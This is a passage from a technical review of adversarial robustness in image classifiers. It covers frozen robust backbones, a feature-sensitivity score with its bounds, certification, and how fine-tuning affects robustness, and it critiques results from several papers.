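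- the grammar check, the limit on changed words and the limit on queries;
- accuracy under attack, and the success rate with its denominator;
- how many successful examples people read, whether they judged the meaning or the correct label, and what share they accepted.

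## Keeping a robust ResNet frozen and training only a new output layer

The least compute-intensive way to get some adversarial robustness on a new image task is to download a robustly pretrained ResNet, freeze it and train a new output layer on ordinary images. Someone else has already done the adversarial training, which is slow. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, cite a ResNet-18 that took one hour to train normally on CIFAR-10 and 20 hours adversarially.

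The robustness that transfers varies widely between tasks. In tests by Nern and colleagues, the same robust ImageNet backbone had 85% robust accuracy on landscape and street photographs but 0% on pictures of clothing. They traced much of the difference to how far an attacker can move the backbone's features, which anyone can estimate without labelling new images.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

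For each image, the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score takes the largest shift in features that any allowed change to the image can cause. It then averages these shifts over n images:

$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\;\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

Nern and colleagues estimate the maximum with PGD, which here maximizes the distance between the original and altered features instead of the classification loss. They take 20 steps of size 0.7ε, the settings that gave the highest scores. The calculation needs no labels or output layer, so the same score applies to any linear classifier later trained on those features.

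A few very unstable images can make an average misleading. If an attacker can shift the features of three images by 0.5, 0.5 and 5, the average score is 2, although two of the three are quite stable.

### Theorem 1: the gap between clean and adversarial loss

Let 𝓛 be the expected loss on unaltered images and 𝓛_adv the expected loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each one. Theorem 1 limits the gap between them. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of n images,

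$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\;\le\; C_1\,L(W)\,\mathrm{AS}\;+\;C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

C₁ bounds how fast the loss can change with the class scores. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. C₂ is the largest value the loss can take.

To derive the first term of the bound, suppose the attack shifts the feature vector by Δg. The score for class i then changes by the dot product of row Wᵢ and Δg, which is at most ‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Δg‖ in size by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So no score changes by more than t, the length of the longest row times ‖Δg‖. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, minus the correct class's score. Each part changes by at most t, so the loss changes by at most 2t. Averaging this limit over the images gives the first term.

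The second term allows for sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent, bounded values is likely to be from the true mean. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, this term is 0.014 C₂. This step assumes that W was fixed before the images were drawn, so they can't be the images used to train the output layer.

The bound is too loose to forecast the gap in loss numerically. It held in all six combinations of backbone and dataset that Nern and colleagues tried, but it was between 12 and 55 times the measured gap. For the ImageNet backbone on CIFAR-10, the score was 15.7 and the longest row of W had length 1.9, so the first term was 2 × 1.9 × 15.7, or about 60, while the measured gap was 4.14.

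They also argue that the theorem supports penalising large weights in the output layer. With such a penalty, the length of the longest row of W fell from 1.9 to 1.4 and the gap fell from 4.14 to 3.57. However, the gap can shrink without making any prediction more robust. For example, halving every entry of W halves all the scores. This usually reduces the attack's effect on the loss, but the same class still has the highest score for every input, so exactly the same attacks succeed. The paper doesn't report robust accuracy for the penalised layers, so it doesn't establish whether the penalty improves robustness.

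Theorem 1 also covers regression. In one test, a small network learned to predict the orientation of simple shapes, and new linear layers then predicted their size and position. After adjusting for the size of W, the gap in loss was at most 0.10 with adversarial pretraining and at least 1.2 with standard pretraining.

### Theorem 2: when a single prediction is safe

Theorem 2 deals with one image at a time. Let Δ_max be the largest shift in features that any allowed change to image x can cause. If the model assigns x to class y, no allowed change can alter that answer as long as

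$$\Delta_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|}\qquad\text{for every other class } j$$

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the boundary between classes y and j. The attacker cannot change the prediction without moving the features at least as far as the nearest of these boundaries.

To prove this, consider the lead of class y over another class j. After the attack it is

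$$f(x)_y-f(x)_j+(W_y-W_j)\,\Delta g$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last term can reduce the lead by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖Δg‖. Class y therefore stays ahead of class j if ‖Δg‖ is smaller than the original lead divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖. Halving W doesn't change this threshold, because it halves both the lead and ‖W_y − W_j‖.

In an invented example, a photograph has features (3, 1), and the rows of W are (2, 0) for cat, (0, 2) for dog and (−1, −1) for bird. The photograph's scores for the three classes are then 6, 2 and −4.

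| Rival class | Cat's lead | Norm of the difference in rows | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Bird | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the attacker can shift the features by at most 1.2, the answer must remain "cat". If the limit is 1.6, the answer depends on which shifts the attacker can actually produce. A shift of 1.6 straight towards the dog boundary gives (1.87, 2.13) and changes the answer to "dog", which scores 4.26 against 3.74 for "cat", while a shift of 1.6 parallel to the boundary gives (4.13, 2.13) and leaves the answer as "cat", with 8.26 against 4.26 for "dog".

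The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. With a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100, only 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images met the condition, while 42.2% withstood the attack. Every image that met the condition in this test also withstood the attack, as the theorem implies. In a second, apparently identical test, 11.3% of images met the condition.

### Results for two robust backbones

Nern and colleagues used two wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than standard ResNets. The first, a WideResNet-34-10 with about 46 million parameters, was robustly pretrained on CIFAR-100, and they attacked it at 8/255, the budget used in pretraining. The second, a WideResNet-50-2 with about 66 million parameters, was robustly pretrained on ImageNet, and they attacked it at 1/255. They used a smaller budget for the second model because enlarging small images to 256 × 256 pixels turns each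 original pixel into a block of pixels.

The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (six kinds of landscape and street scene).

| Backbone | New task | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
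| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% | 0% |

On their own pretraining images, the CIFAR-100 backbone scored 1.0 and the ImageNet backbone scored 1.27. The ImageNet backbone's score was about twice as high on Intel Image as on ImageNet, and most of its robustness transferred. Its score was 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST, where little or no robustness transferred. Clean accuracy did not predict this loss, since it was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 than on Intel Image.

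Smaller differences in the score are much less informative. The CIFAR-100 backbone scored twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the attack overturned a smaller share of its correct answers on Fashion-MNIST (33%) than on CIFAR-10 (40%). The score doesn't account for how far the images lie from the class boundaries. It also varies between measurements. The same backbone scored 1.0 on CIFAR-100 in one experiment and 0.835 in another.

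A more controlled test blurred CIFAR-100 images without changing their classes. As the blur increased, the score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 63.9%. Grainy noise had a similar but smaller effect. Robustness can therefore fall much faster than accuracy as images differ more from the pretraining data, even when the classes stay the same.

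### Enlarging small images

Some of the ImageNet backbone's trouble with CIFAR-10 came from the enlargement. Nern and colleagues retrained the output layer on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to three different sizes:

| Input size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 92% | 16% | 15.7 |
| 128 × 128 | 86% | 57% | 12.7 |
| 64 × 64 | 64% | 48% | 8.2 |

Halving the width and height lowered clean accuracy by six points and raised robust accuracy by 41 points. The AS score fell by only a fifth, so it would not have predicted such a large gain in robust accuracy.

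The attack seems to have altered the colour images after they were enlarged from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256, which would give it 196,608 values to change instead of 3,072. If real attackers can only submit the small file, the test should also attack that file, treating the enlargement as part of the model.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) got better results from the same kind of transfer. They froze a ResNet-50 that had been robustly pretrained on ImageNet at 5/255, enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 and trained a new output layer. The model reached 88.3% clean accuracy and 22.7% robust accuracy at 5/255. Its robust accuracy was higher than in the 256 × 256 test above, even though the perturbation budget was five times as large. The backbone, resizing and training all differed between the two tests, and nobody has worked out which of these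 differences matters. At the least, severe losses from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 are not inevitable at small budgets, and a robustness figure from one pipeline may not apply to another.

A ResNet-50 adversarially trained directly on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images had 53.1% robust accuracy, more than twice that of the frozen one, but its clean accuracy was considerably lower.

### Why the score is not a certificate

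PGD may miss the change that moves the features furthest, so the estimated AS score may be too low but not too high. An image can then appear to meet the condition in Theorem 2 when it doesn't. The perfect agreement between the theorem and the attack doesn't rule this out, because the AS score and the attack both rely on PGD, and both searches may have missed a stronger change to the image.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish a robust model, whose answers small changes do not alter, from a certifiable one, for which a computation can prove this. A certificate needs a proven upper limit on the network's sensitivity. One such limit is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that a change of length r in the input moves the scores by at most Lr. If both lengths are ℓ2 norms, no change shorter than

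$$\frac{f(x)_y-\max_{j\neq y}f(x)_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. The formula closely resembles Theorem 2, but L covers every possible input. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid L for an ordinary ResNet, but it is usually so large that the certificate is worthless. Useful certificates generally need a network trained to keep L small.

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, adapt this idea to a frozen backbone that runs as a cloud service. The customer calculates how far an image's features can move before the customer's classifier changes its answer. The service then searches for the largest size of input change that it can prove will keep the features within that distance. They pretrained backbones on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and adapted them to the house-number images of SVHN. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.011 with standard pretraining,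 0.014 with adversarial pretraining and 0.275 with pretraining that penalised how much the layers could amplify changes. Adversarial pretraining therefore certified almost no robustness, although an attack wouldn't necessarily have succeeded. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) uses a similar penalty and reports better results against actual attacks after transfer.

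*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* penalizes only the hidden layers, because the next user will replace the output layer.

The AS score also depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the features by 10 and dividing W by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the score ten times as high. The score is therefore useful for comparing datasets on one frozen model at one budget, but not for ranking different checkpoints.

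Measures based on the angle between feature vectors avoid this problem, because scaling doesn't change angles. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound much like Theorem 1 with an angle-based measure in place of the AS score. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and certifies the angle. Its method averages a frozen backbone's features over many noisy copies of the image, which provably limits how far an attacker can turn the averaged vector. The guarantee covers ℓ2 changes to the image, and the averaging makes each prediction slower.

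### Feature purification

Theorems 1 and 2 assume a backbone with stable features. To explain how adversarial training produces these features, Xing and colleagues propose feature purification, building on earlier work on networks trained for a single task. They model an image as a combination of a few elements from a large set. Their network has one hidden layer, whose units activate only when their input is strong enough.

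Suppose one unit responds to both wheels and beaks. A photograph of a car activates it, so even a faint trace of a beak added by an attacker affects the output. If wheels and beaks have separate units, the trace is too weak to activate the beak unit, so the attacker can only interfere with features that are actually in the photograph.

In this model, many networks fit unaltered data almost equally well, including some whose units mix several elements. Only networks in which nearly every unit responds to a single element get close to the lowest adversarial loss. If k elements are present and each unit mixes m of them, the attack's effect on the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε√(mk), compared with ε√k for purified units, so mixing nine elements per unit would make the attack about three times as damaging. A new output layer trained on clean images keeps the advantage of purified units.

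The theory assumes that elements combine into images in the same way in both tasks, which may not hold when moving from ImageNet photographs to enlarged pictures of clothing. The proof also covers only a two-layer network. Purification does not help if every element is always present.

Xing and colleagues tested whether a ResNet-18 classifier inherits robustness from its pretrained backbone. They trained a new output layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked the model with perturbations of up to 8/255. Some of the backbones came from contrastive pretraining, which uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar features for two versions of the same image.

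| Pretraining data | Pretraining method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with labels | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, contrastive | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, with labels | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, contrastive | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 84.0% | 0.1% |
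| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, with labels | 32.3% | 13.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, contrastive | 77.4% | 15.0% |

Most of the backbone's robustness transferred in the first two rows, which involve no new task. With different pretraining data, robust accuracy was between 11% and 19%, which is far better than zero but hardly supports the paper's conclusion that clean training is enough downstream. Contrastive pretraining did better than pretraining with labels on both new-task comparisons, although the labelled Tiny-ImageNet run may have gone wrong, since its clean accuracy was only 32.3%.

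In a related result, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarially pretrained, simplified transformers can adapt robustly to a family of new classification tasks from ordinary examples alone.

### Standard backbones

A new output layer can't make up for a backbone without robust pretraining. When Xing and colleagues froze a standard CIFAR-10 backbone and trained the output layer adversarially, robust accuracy reached only 10.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 47.7%.

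Standard backbones differ in how easily weaker attacks fool them, and these differences carry over to new tasks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared eight ResNet-50 checkpoints, seven of them pretrained without labels. Averaged over several attacks, the loss of accuracy ranged from 46% to 57% on ImageNet and from 51% to 60% after linear probing on other datasets, with a correlation of about 0.94 between the two sets of losses. This is not a reason to rely on the best of the eight, because the average includes attacks that use one fixed perturbation for every image, which are easier to resist. Under 20-step PGD, the standard ResNet-50 tested by Shafahi and colleagues kept only 0.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

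The pattern also disappeared in object detection and in segmentation, which labels every pixel. All eight frozen backbones lost roughly three quarters or more of their performance on these tasks. Detectors and segmentation models have several trainable layers on top of the backbone, so theorems about a single linear layer don't apply to them.

### Training more than one layer

Shafahi and colleagues tested which layers a network's robustness depends on. They divided an adversarially trained WideResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on ordinary images from the same dataset. Retraining only the last few blocks did not lower robust accuracy, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more. If a linear probe isn't accurate enough, one could therefore try training the last block as well, measuring robust accuracy each time another block is unfrozen. The number of blocks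 that can be retrained without losing robustness may be smaller on a new dataset.

Adding new layers on top of the frozen backbone is another option. On CIFAR-100, a linear layer on the robust ImageNet backbone fitted 88.8% of the training images. Adding one hidden layer raised this to 100% but did not improve validation accuracy.

This experiment also produced an example of masked gradients. With a standard backbone and five hidden layers, the model appeared to have 6.6% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for a linear layer. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that near-certain predictions were making the gradients vanish, so they switched to an attack whose loss doesn't have this problem, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. With the robust backbone, the extra layers did not reduce robust accuracy under either attack.

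Freezing is most attractive when labels are scarce. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, training a linear probe on clean images with the robust ImageNet backbone frozen gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially fine-tuning the backbone. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the probe, but the probe remained more accurate on clean images and trained about three times faster. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that training the new layer on adversarial examples can also help, mainly on datasets where an ordinary linear probe already works well.

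### Freezing compared with full fine-tuning

Freezing protects robustness only if the backbone is already robust on the new images. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images, and with probing followed by fine-tuning. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The budgets are again 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

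| Backbone | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (70.9%) | 3.9% (94.2%) | 1.4% (93.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (84%) | 40% (95.1%) | 36% (95%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% (78.5%) | 7.5% (90.1%) | 27.1% (89.2%) |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (92.4%) | 38.4% (98.6%) | 44.5% (98.5%) |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% (87.2%) | 63.5% (95.7%) | 73.9% (95.6%) |
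| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% (91.2%) | 85.8% (93.9%) | 85.9% (93.9%) |

Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 backbone raised clean accuracy but removed much of the robustness, since the ordinary loss does not reward stable features. Fine-tuning the ImageNet backbone raised both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

The AS scores help explain the reversal. Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's score from 0.98 to 8.93 on CIFAR-10 but lowered the ImageNet backbone's score from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-100 backbone's features were stable before fine-tuning and became less so, while the ImageNet backbone's features were so unstable on pictures of clothing that ordinary training made them more stable.

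A score many times higher on the new images than on the pretraining images is therefore a reason to try fine-tuning. It doesn't predict how robust the fine-tuned model will be, because fine-tuning changes the backbone that was scored. The two backbones also differed in architecture, pretraining data, training schedule and attack budget, so the reversal may have other causes. In particular, 1/255 is a very small budget, and the gains on the ImageNet backbone might disappear at 4/255.

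### Distillation: fine-tuning close to the robust features

Shafahi and colleagues found a compromise between freezing the backbone and letting it change freely. They fine-tune all the weights on clean images, but add a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust backbone g₀:

$$\ell\big(W g(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2$$

They train only the output layer for the first half of the run, then the backbone as well. They compute the original features once and store them, which saves time but rules out random crops and flips during training. These are the results of moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255:

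| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.1% | 17.7% |

At λ = 0.005, distillation raised clean accuracy seven points above that of the frozen backbone and kept almost all of the robustness. When the penalty was five times smaller, the model lost most of its robustness, so λ has to be tuned carefully by measuring both clean and adversarial accuracy.

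The method has no guarantee behind it. By the triangle inequality, an attack can shift the new features by at most

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\|+\|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|+\|g_0(x)-g(x)\|$$

Robust pretraining keeps the second term small if the robustness carries over to the new images, and the penalty keeps the third term small. Nothing controls the first term, because training never uses altered images. The new backbone could match the old one on every clean image and still differ from it on altered ones.

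The choice of checkpoint may matter more than distillation. On the same transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, at the same budget, the frozen backbone used by Nern and colleagues had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 17.7% here, with similar clean accuracy. Different PGD settings may account for some of the gap, but their backbone also came from a newer adversarial training recipe. Comparing several robust checkpoints under one attack is therefore worthwhile before trying to improve any of them.

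## What ordinary fine-tuning does to an image model's robustness

Most people who adapt a ResNet start from a standard ImageNet checkpoint and fine-tune all of it on ordinary images. The resulting model is usually more accurate than one trained from scratch but often easier to fool, partly because it keeps weaknesses from the pretrained model. The outcome is harder to predict with a robust checkpoint, since Nern and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could either destroy or improve its robustness.

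### Non-robust features

A feature is a pattern in an image that helps predict the label. It is non-robust if it helps on unaltered images but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a change within the budget. At a budget of 4/255, the outline of a cat's ears is probably robust, but a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats is not.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, borrow a simplified model from earlier work that shows why such features are useful. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. If η is 0.0233, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 50.9% of the time. But the average of 10,000 such features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is 2.33 standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99%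 of the time.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.0466 against the label, the mean of the average moves to −0.0233y and accuracy falls to 1%, even though the shift is less than a twentieth of each feature's random variation. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using these features.

### Fine-tuned ResNets compared with ResNets trained from scratch

Measuring what pretraining contributes requires a comparison with a network trained on the same data without it. John and Behmanush had no such network, so their results couldn't have shown this even if their attacks had been sound. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, trained ResNet-18 separately in three ways on each of seven datasets: from scratch, by linear probing and by full fine-tuning. Five of the datasets appear in earlier sections. The sixth, NICO, contains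 photographs of animals and objects in varied settings. The researchers made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting the 26 letters and adding noise, with 1,000 training images per letter.

These are the accuracies in per cent. The robust figures are for a ten-step PGD attack.

| Dataset | Clean, from scratch | Clean, fine-tuned | Robust, from scratch | Robust, linear probing | Robust, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
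| Pets | 60.6 | 89.8 | 40.2 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| NICO | 81.3 | 94.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 28.3 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 92.0 | 56.0 | 8.2 | 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| Food-101 | 74.5 | 78.9 | 28.2 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

On all seven datasets, the fine-tuned network was less robust than the one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 56 points. Full fine-tuning also outperformed linear probing on every dataset, so freezing a standard backbone does not protect its robustness.

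### A stronger attack shrinks the gap

The robust accuracies in that table are much too high. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as ε = 0.5 without stating the pixel scale. They probably mean half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. They can't mean the 0-to-1 scale, because a budget of 0.5 there would let the attacker turn every image grey. The ten PGD steps add up to only 1.25ε, whereas they add up to 5ε in the typical settings described earlier.

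Zhang and colleagues also ran FGSM and AutoAttack at the same ε. Averaged over the six photographic datasets, their figures give these robust accuracies:

| Attack | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 48.2% | 27.7% |
| PGD, ten steps | 48.1% | 19.0% |
| AutoAttack | 7.8% | 3.5% |

Ten steps of PGD did no better than one step of FGSM against the networks trained from scratch, which is a standard sign of a failing attack. AutoAttack removed most of these networks' apparent robustness and cut the gap from 29 points to 4. On Flowers, PGD at ε = 2 left the network trained from scratch with 39.3% accuracy, but AutoAttack left it with 3.5% at ε = 0.5. A larger budget can only help the attacker, so the network's true accuracy at ε = 2 is at most 3.5%.

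The paper states that the fine-tuned network was less robust by every criterion, but its results include two exceptions. The fine-tuned network did better on Flowers under AutoAttack (11.4% against 3.5%) and slightly better on Food-101 under FGSM at ε = 2. The difference remains large under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the network trained from scratch kept 18.6% and the fine-tuned one 0.4%, and on Alphabet, where they kept 99.7% and 0%. Pretraining therefore does seem to reduce robustness on most of these tasks, although neither network is very robust on ordinary photographs.

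### Evidence that fine-tuned models inherit the weakness

A fine-tuned network could be fragile because of what it learned on the new task or because of what it kept from ImageNet. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations, fixed patterns that each make a model misclassify most images they are added to. Their perturbations were targeted, so each one pushed every image towards a chosen class.

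On Alphabet, the pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible pieces of the target letter, such as the edges of an "A". The pattern for the fine-tuned network looked like noise, but that network classified it as an "A" with 100% confidence even without an image underneath. The fine-tuned network evidently relied on features that are meaningless to a person.

They then applied the same noise pattern to copies of the network saved at different points during fine-tuning. The pattern already worked very well on the early copies, which had seen little of the new data, suggesting that the features it exploits came from the pretrained weights.

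The most direct test was to compute a pattern on the ImageNet model and add it to images from the new tasks. The pattern clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected networks trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks must share some weaknesses with the ImageNet model. The experiment doesn't establish how much of their fragility comes from these shared weaknesses, since an attack aimed at a fine-tuned network can also exploit new ones.

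Inheritance seems to matter most when the new images look least like ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each dataset's features and ImageNet's. The attack success rate tended to rise with this distance, reaching nearly 100% at the largest distances, but seven datasets are too few to establish the exact relationship. Zhang and colleagues also report that an attacker changing an Alphabet image by a given amount could move an ImageNet network's features about 11 times as far as those of a network trained on Alphabet (367.4 against 32.9). However, this measure, like the adversarial sensitivity score, is unreliable for comparing different networks.

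### Larger backbones and different pretraining data

Larger backbones were more robust after fine-tuning. Average robust accuracy rose from 16.7% with ResNet-18 to 29.6% with WideResNet-101-2, which is about 11 times larger, and clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) likewise found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve robustness. The ResNet robust accuracies were measured with the ten-step PGD attack, though, so the larger models' advantage might shrink under AutoAttack, as the other gaps did.

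The choice of pretraining images can improve accuracy and reduce robustness at the same time. Zhang and colleagues compared pretraining on CIFAR-10 with pretraining on ten animal classes from ImageNet, using 50,000 images in each case. After fine-tuning on Pets, the model pretrained on ImageNet had higher clean accuracy (75.9% against 62.9%) but lower robust accuracy (17.0% against 26.5%). The pattern was the same on NICO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the richer content of the ImageNet pictures, which makes the pretraining task harder. The two sets also differ in resolution and in their classes, so the cause remains uncertain.

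### Ordinary fine-tuning of a robust checkpoint

When Zhang and colleagues started from an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it on clean images, much more robustness survived:

| Dataset | Clean, standard start | Clean, robust start | Robust, standard start | Robust, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.8% | 86.0% | 15.7% | 75.4% |
| Flowers | 92.0% | 86.2% | 27.9% | 78.0% |
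| Cars | 81.3% | 61.9% | 18.6% | 45.5% |
| Food-101 | 78.9% | 70.5% | 22.3% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 1.3% | 66.1% |

The drop in clean accuracy ranged from zero on CIFAR-10 to 19 points on Cars. The perturbation budget here is tiny, and these results do not include AutoAttack, so they don't show that the robustness would hold at 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with a penalty on features that change sharply under attack. This raised robust accuracy from 66.1% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 but only from 75.4% to 77.7% on Pets. The method requires searching for harmful changes to the training images, so it takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

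### Robust accuracy can rise and then fall during fine-tuning

The results so far describe finished models, but Li and colleagues measured clean and robust accuracy throughout fine-tuning, as often as every 50 updates at the start. Their model was ViT-Base, a vision transformer with standard pretraining on 14 million images from a larger version of ImageNet. They attacked it at 1/255 with 15 PGD steps.

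They compared seven ways of adapting the model: full fine-tuning, linear probing, and five methods that update less than 4% of the weights. BitFit changes only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA adds small trainable corrections to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules between existing layers, and IA3 learns to scale the existing features up or down.

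Clean accuracy on Caltech-256, an image dataset with 256 object classes, reached about 90% within 1,000 updates for full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and Adapter. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

Some of the early rise is unavoidable, because a model that can't yet classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. The later fall is more informative, because the attack overturned a larger share of correct answers at the end (about 89%) than at the peak (no more than 72%, given clean accuracy of at most about 90%). A failing attack is unlikely to explain the fall, since models usually become more confident as training continues, which tends to weaken PGD and make robust accuracy look higher.

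The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy varied between tasks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly steady while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On three other datasets (Caltech-256, one of 200 bird species, and one of dog breeds), robust accuracy dropped sharply while clean accuracy gained its last ten points or so. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar birds apart requires fine details, which are easier for an attacker to change.

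To compare the methods, they plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy at each measurement. They kept the points that no other point beat on both, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. Larger areas are better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
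| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit did best on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three, where BitFit was only 0.01 behind, so BitFit looks like a sensible first choice among these methods. In the paper's abstract, Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the full set of areas gives 24%. The 57.5% matches the dogs dataset, so the two figures were probably swapped.

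To take advantage of the rise and fall in robustness, a developer can save the model several times during the first epochs and measure its clean and adversarial accuracy on validation images. The potential gain is limited, since even at its peak on Caltech-256 the model misclassified three quarters of the images under attacks with a very small perturbation budget. Li and colleagues did not test ResNets or robust checkpoints, and their robustness may peak at a different time.

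They blame the fall on non-robust features that the model learns from the new data, while Zhang and colleagues blame features kept from pretraining. Both explanations could hold, since a fine-tuned model may inherit weaknesses from pretraining and then acquire others from the new data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which dataset a feature came from, and suggest tracking attacks on both the old and the new images.

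### A faulty derivation

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that updating more weights makes a model easier to attack. It uses the weak features described above. The pretrained classifier gives each of the d features a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They calculate that the weighted sum has mean (d + k)ηy/d and variance (d + k)/d², so that 99% accuracy requires

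$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}$$

On this formula, a larger k lets the classifier reach 99% with weaker features, which Li and colleagues take to mean greater vulnerability.

The mean is right but the variance is wrong. The calculation treats the original and added contributions of a feature as independent, when they come from the same feature. Doubling a weight multiplies that feature's contribution to the variance by four. With k doubled weights and d − k unchanged ones, the variance is

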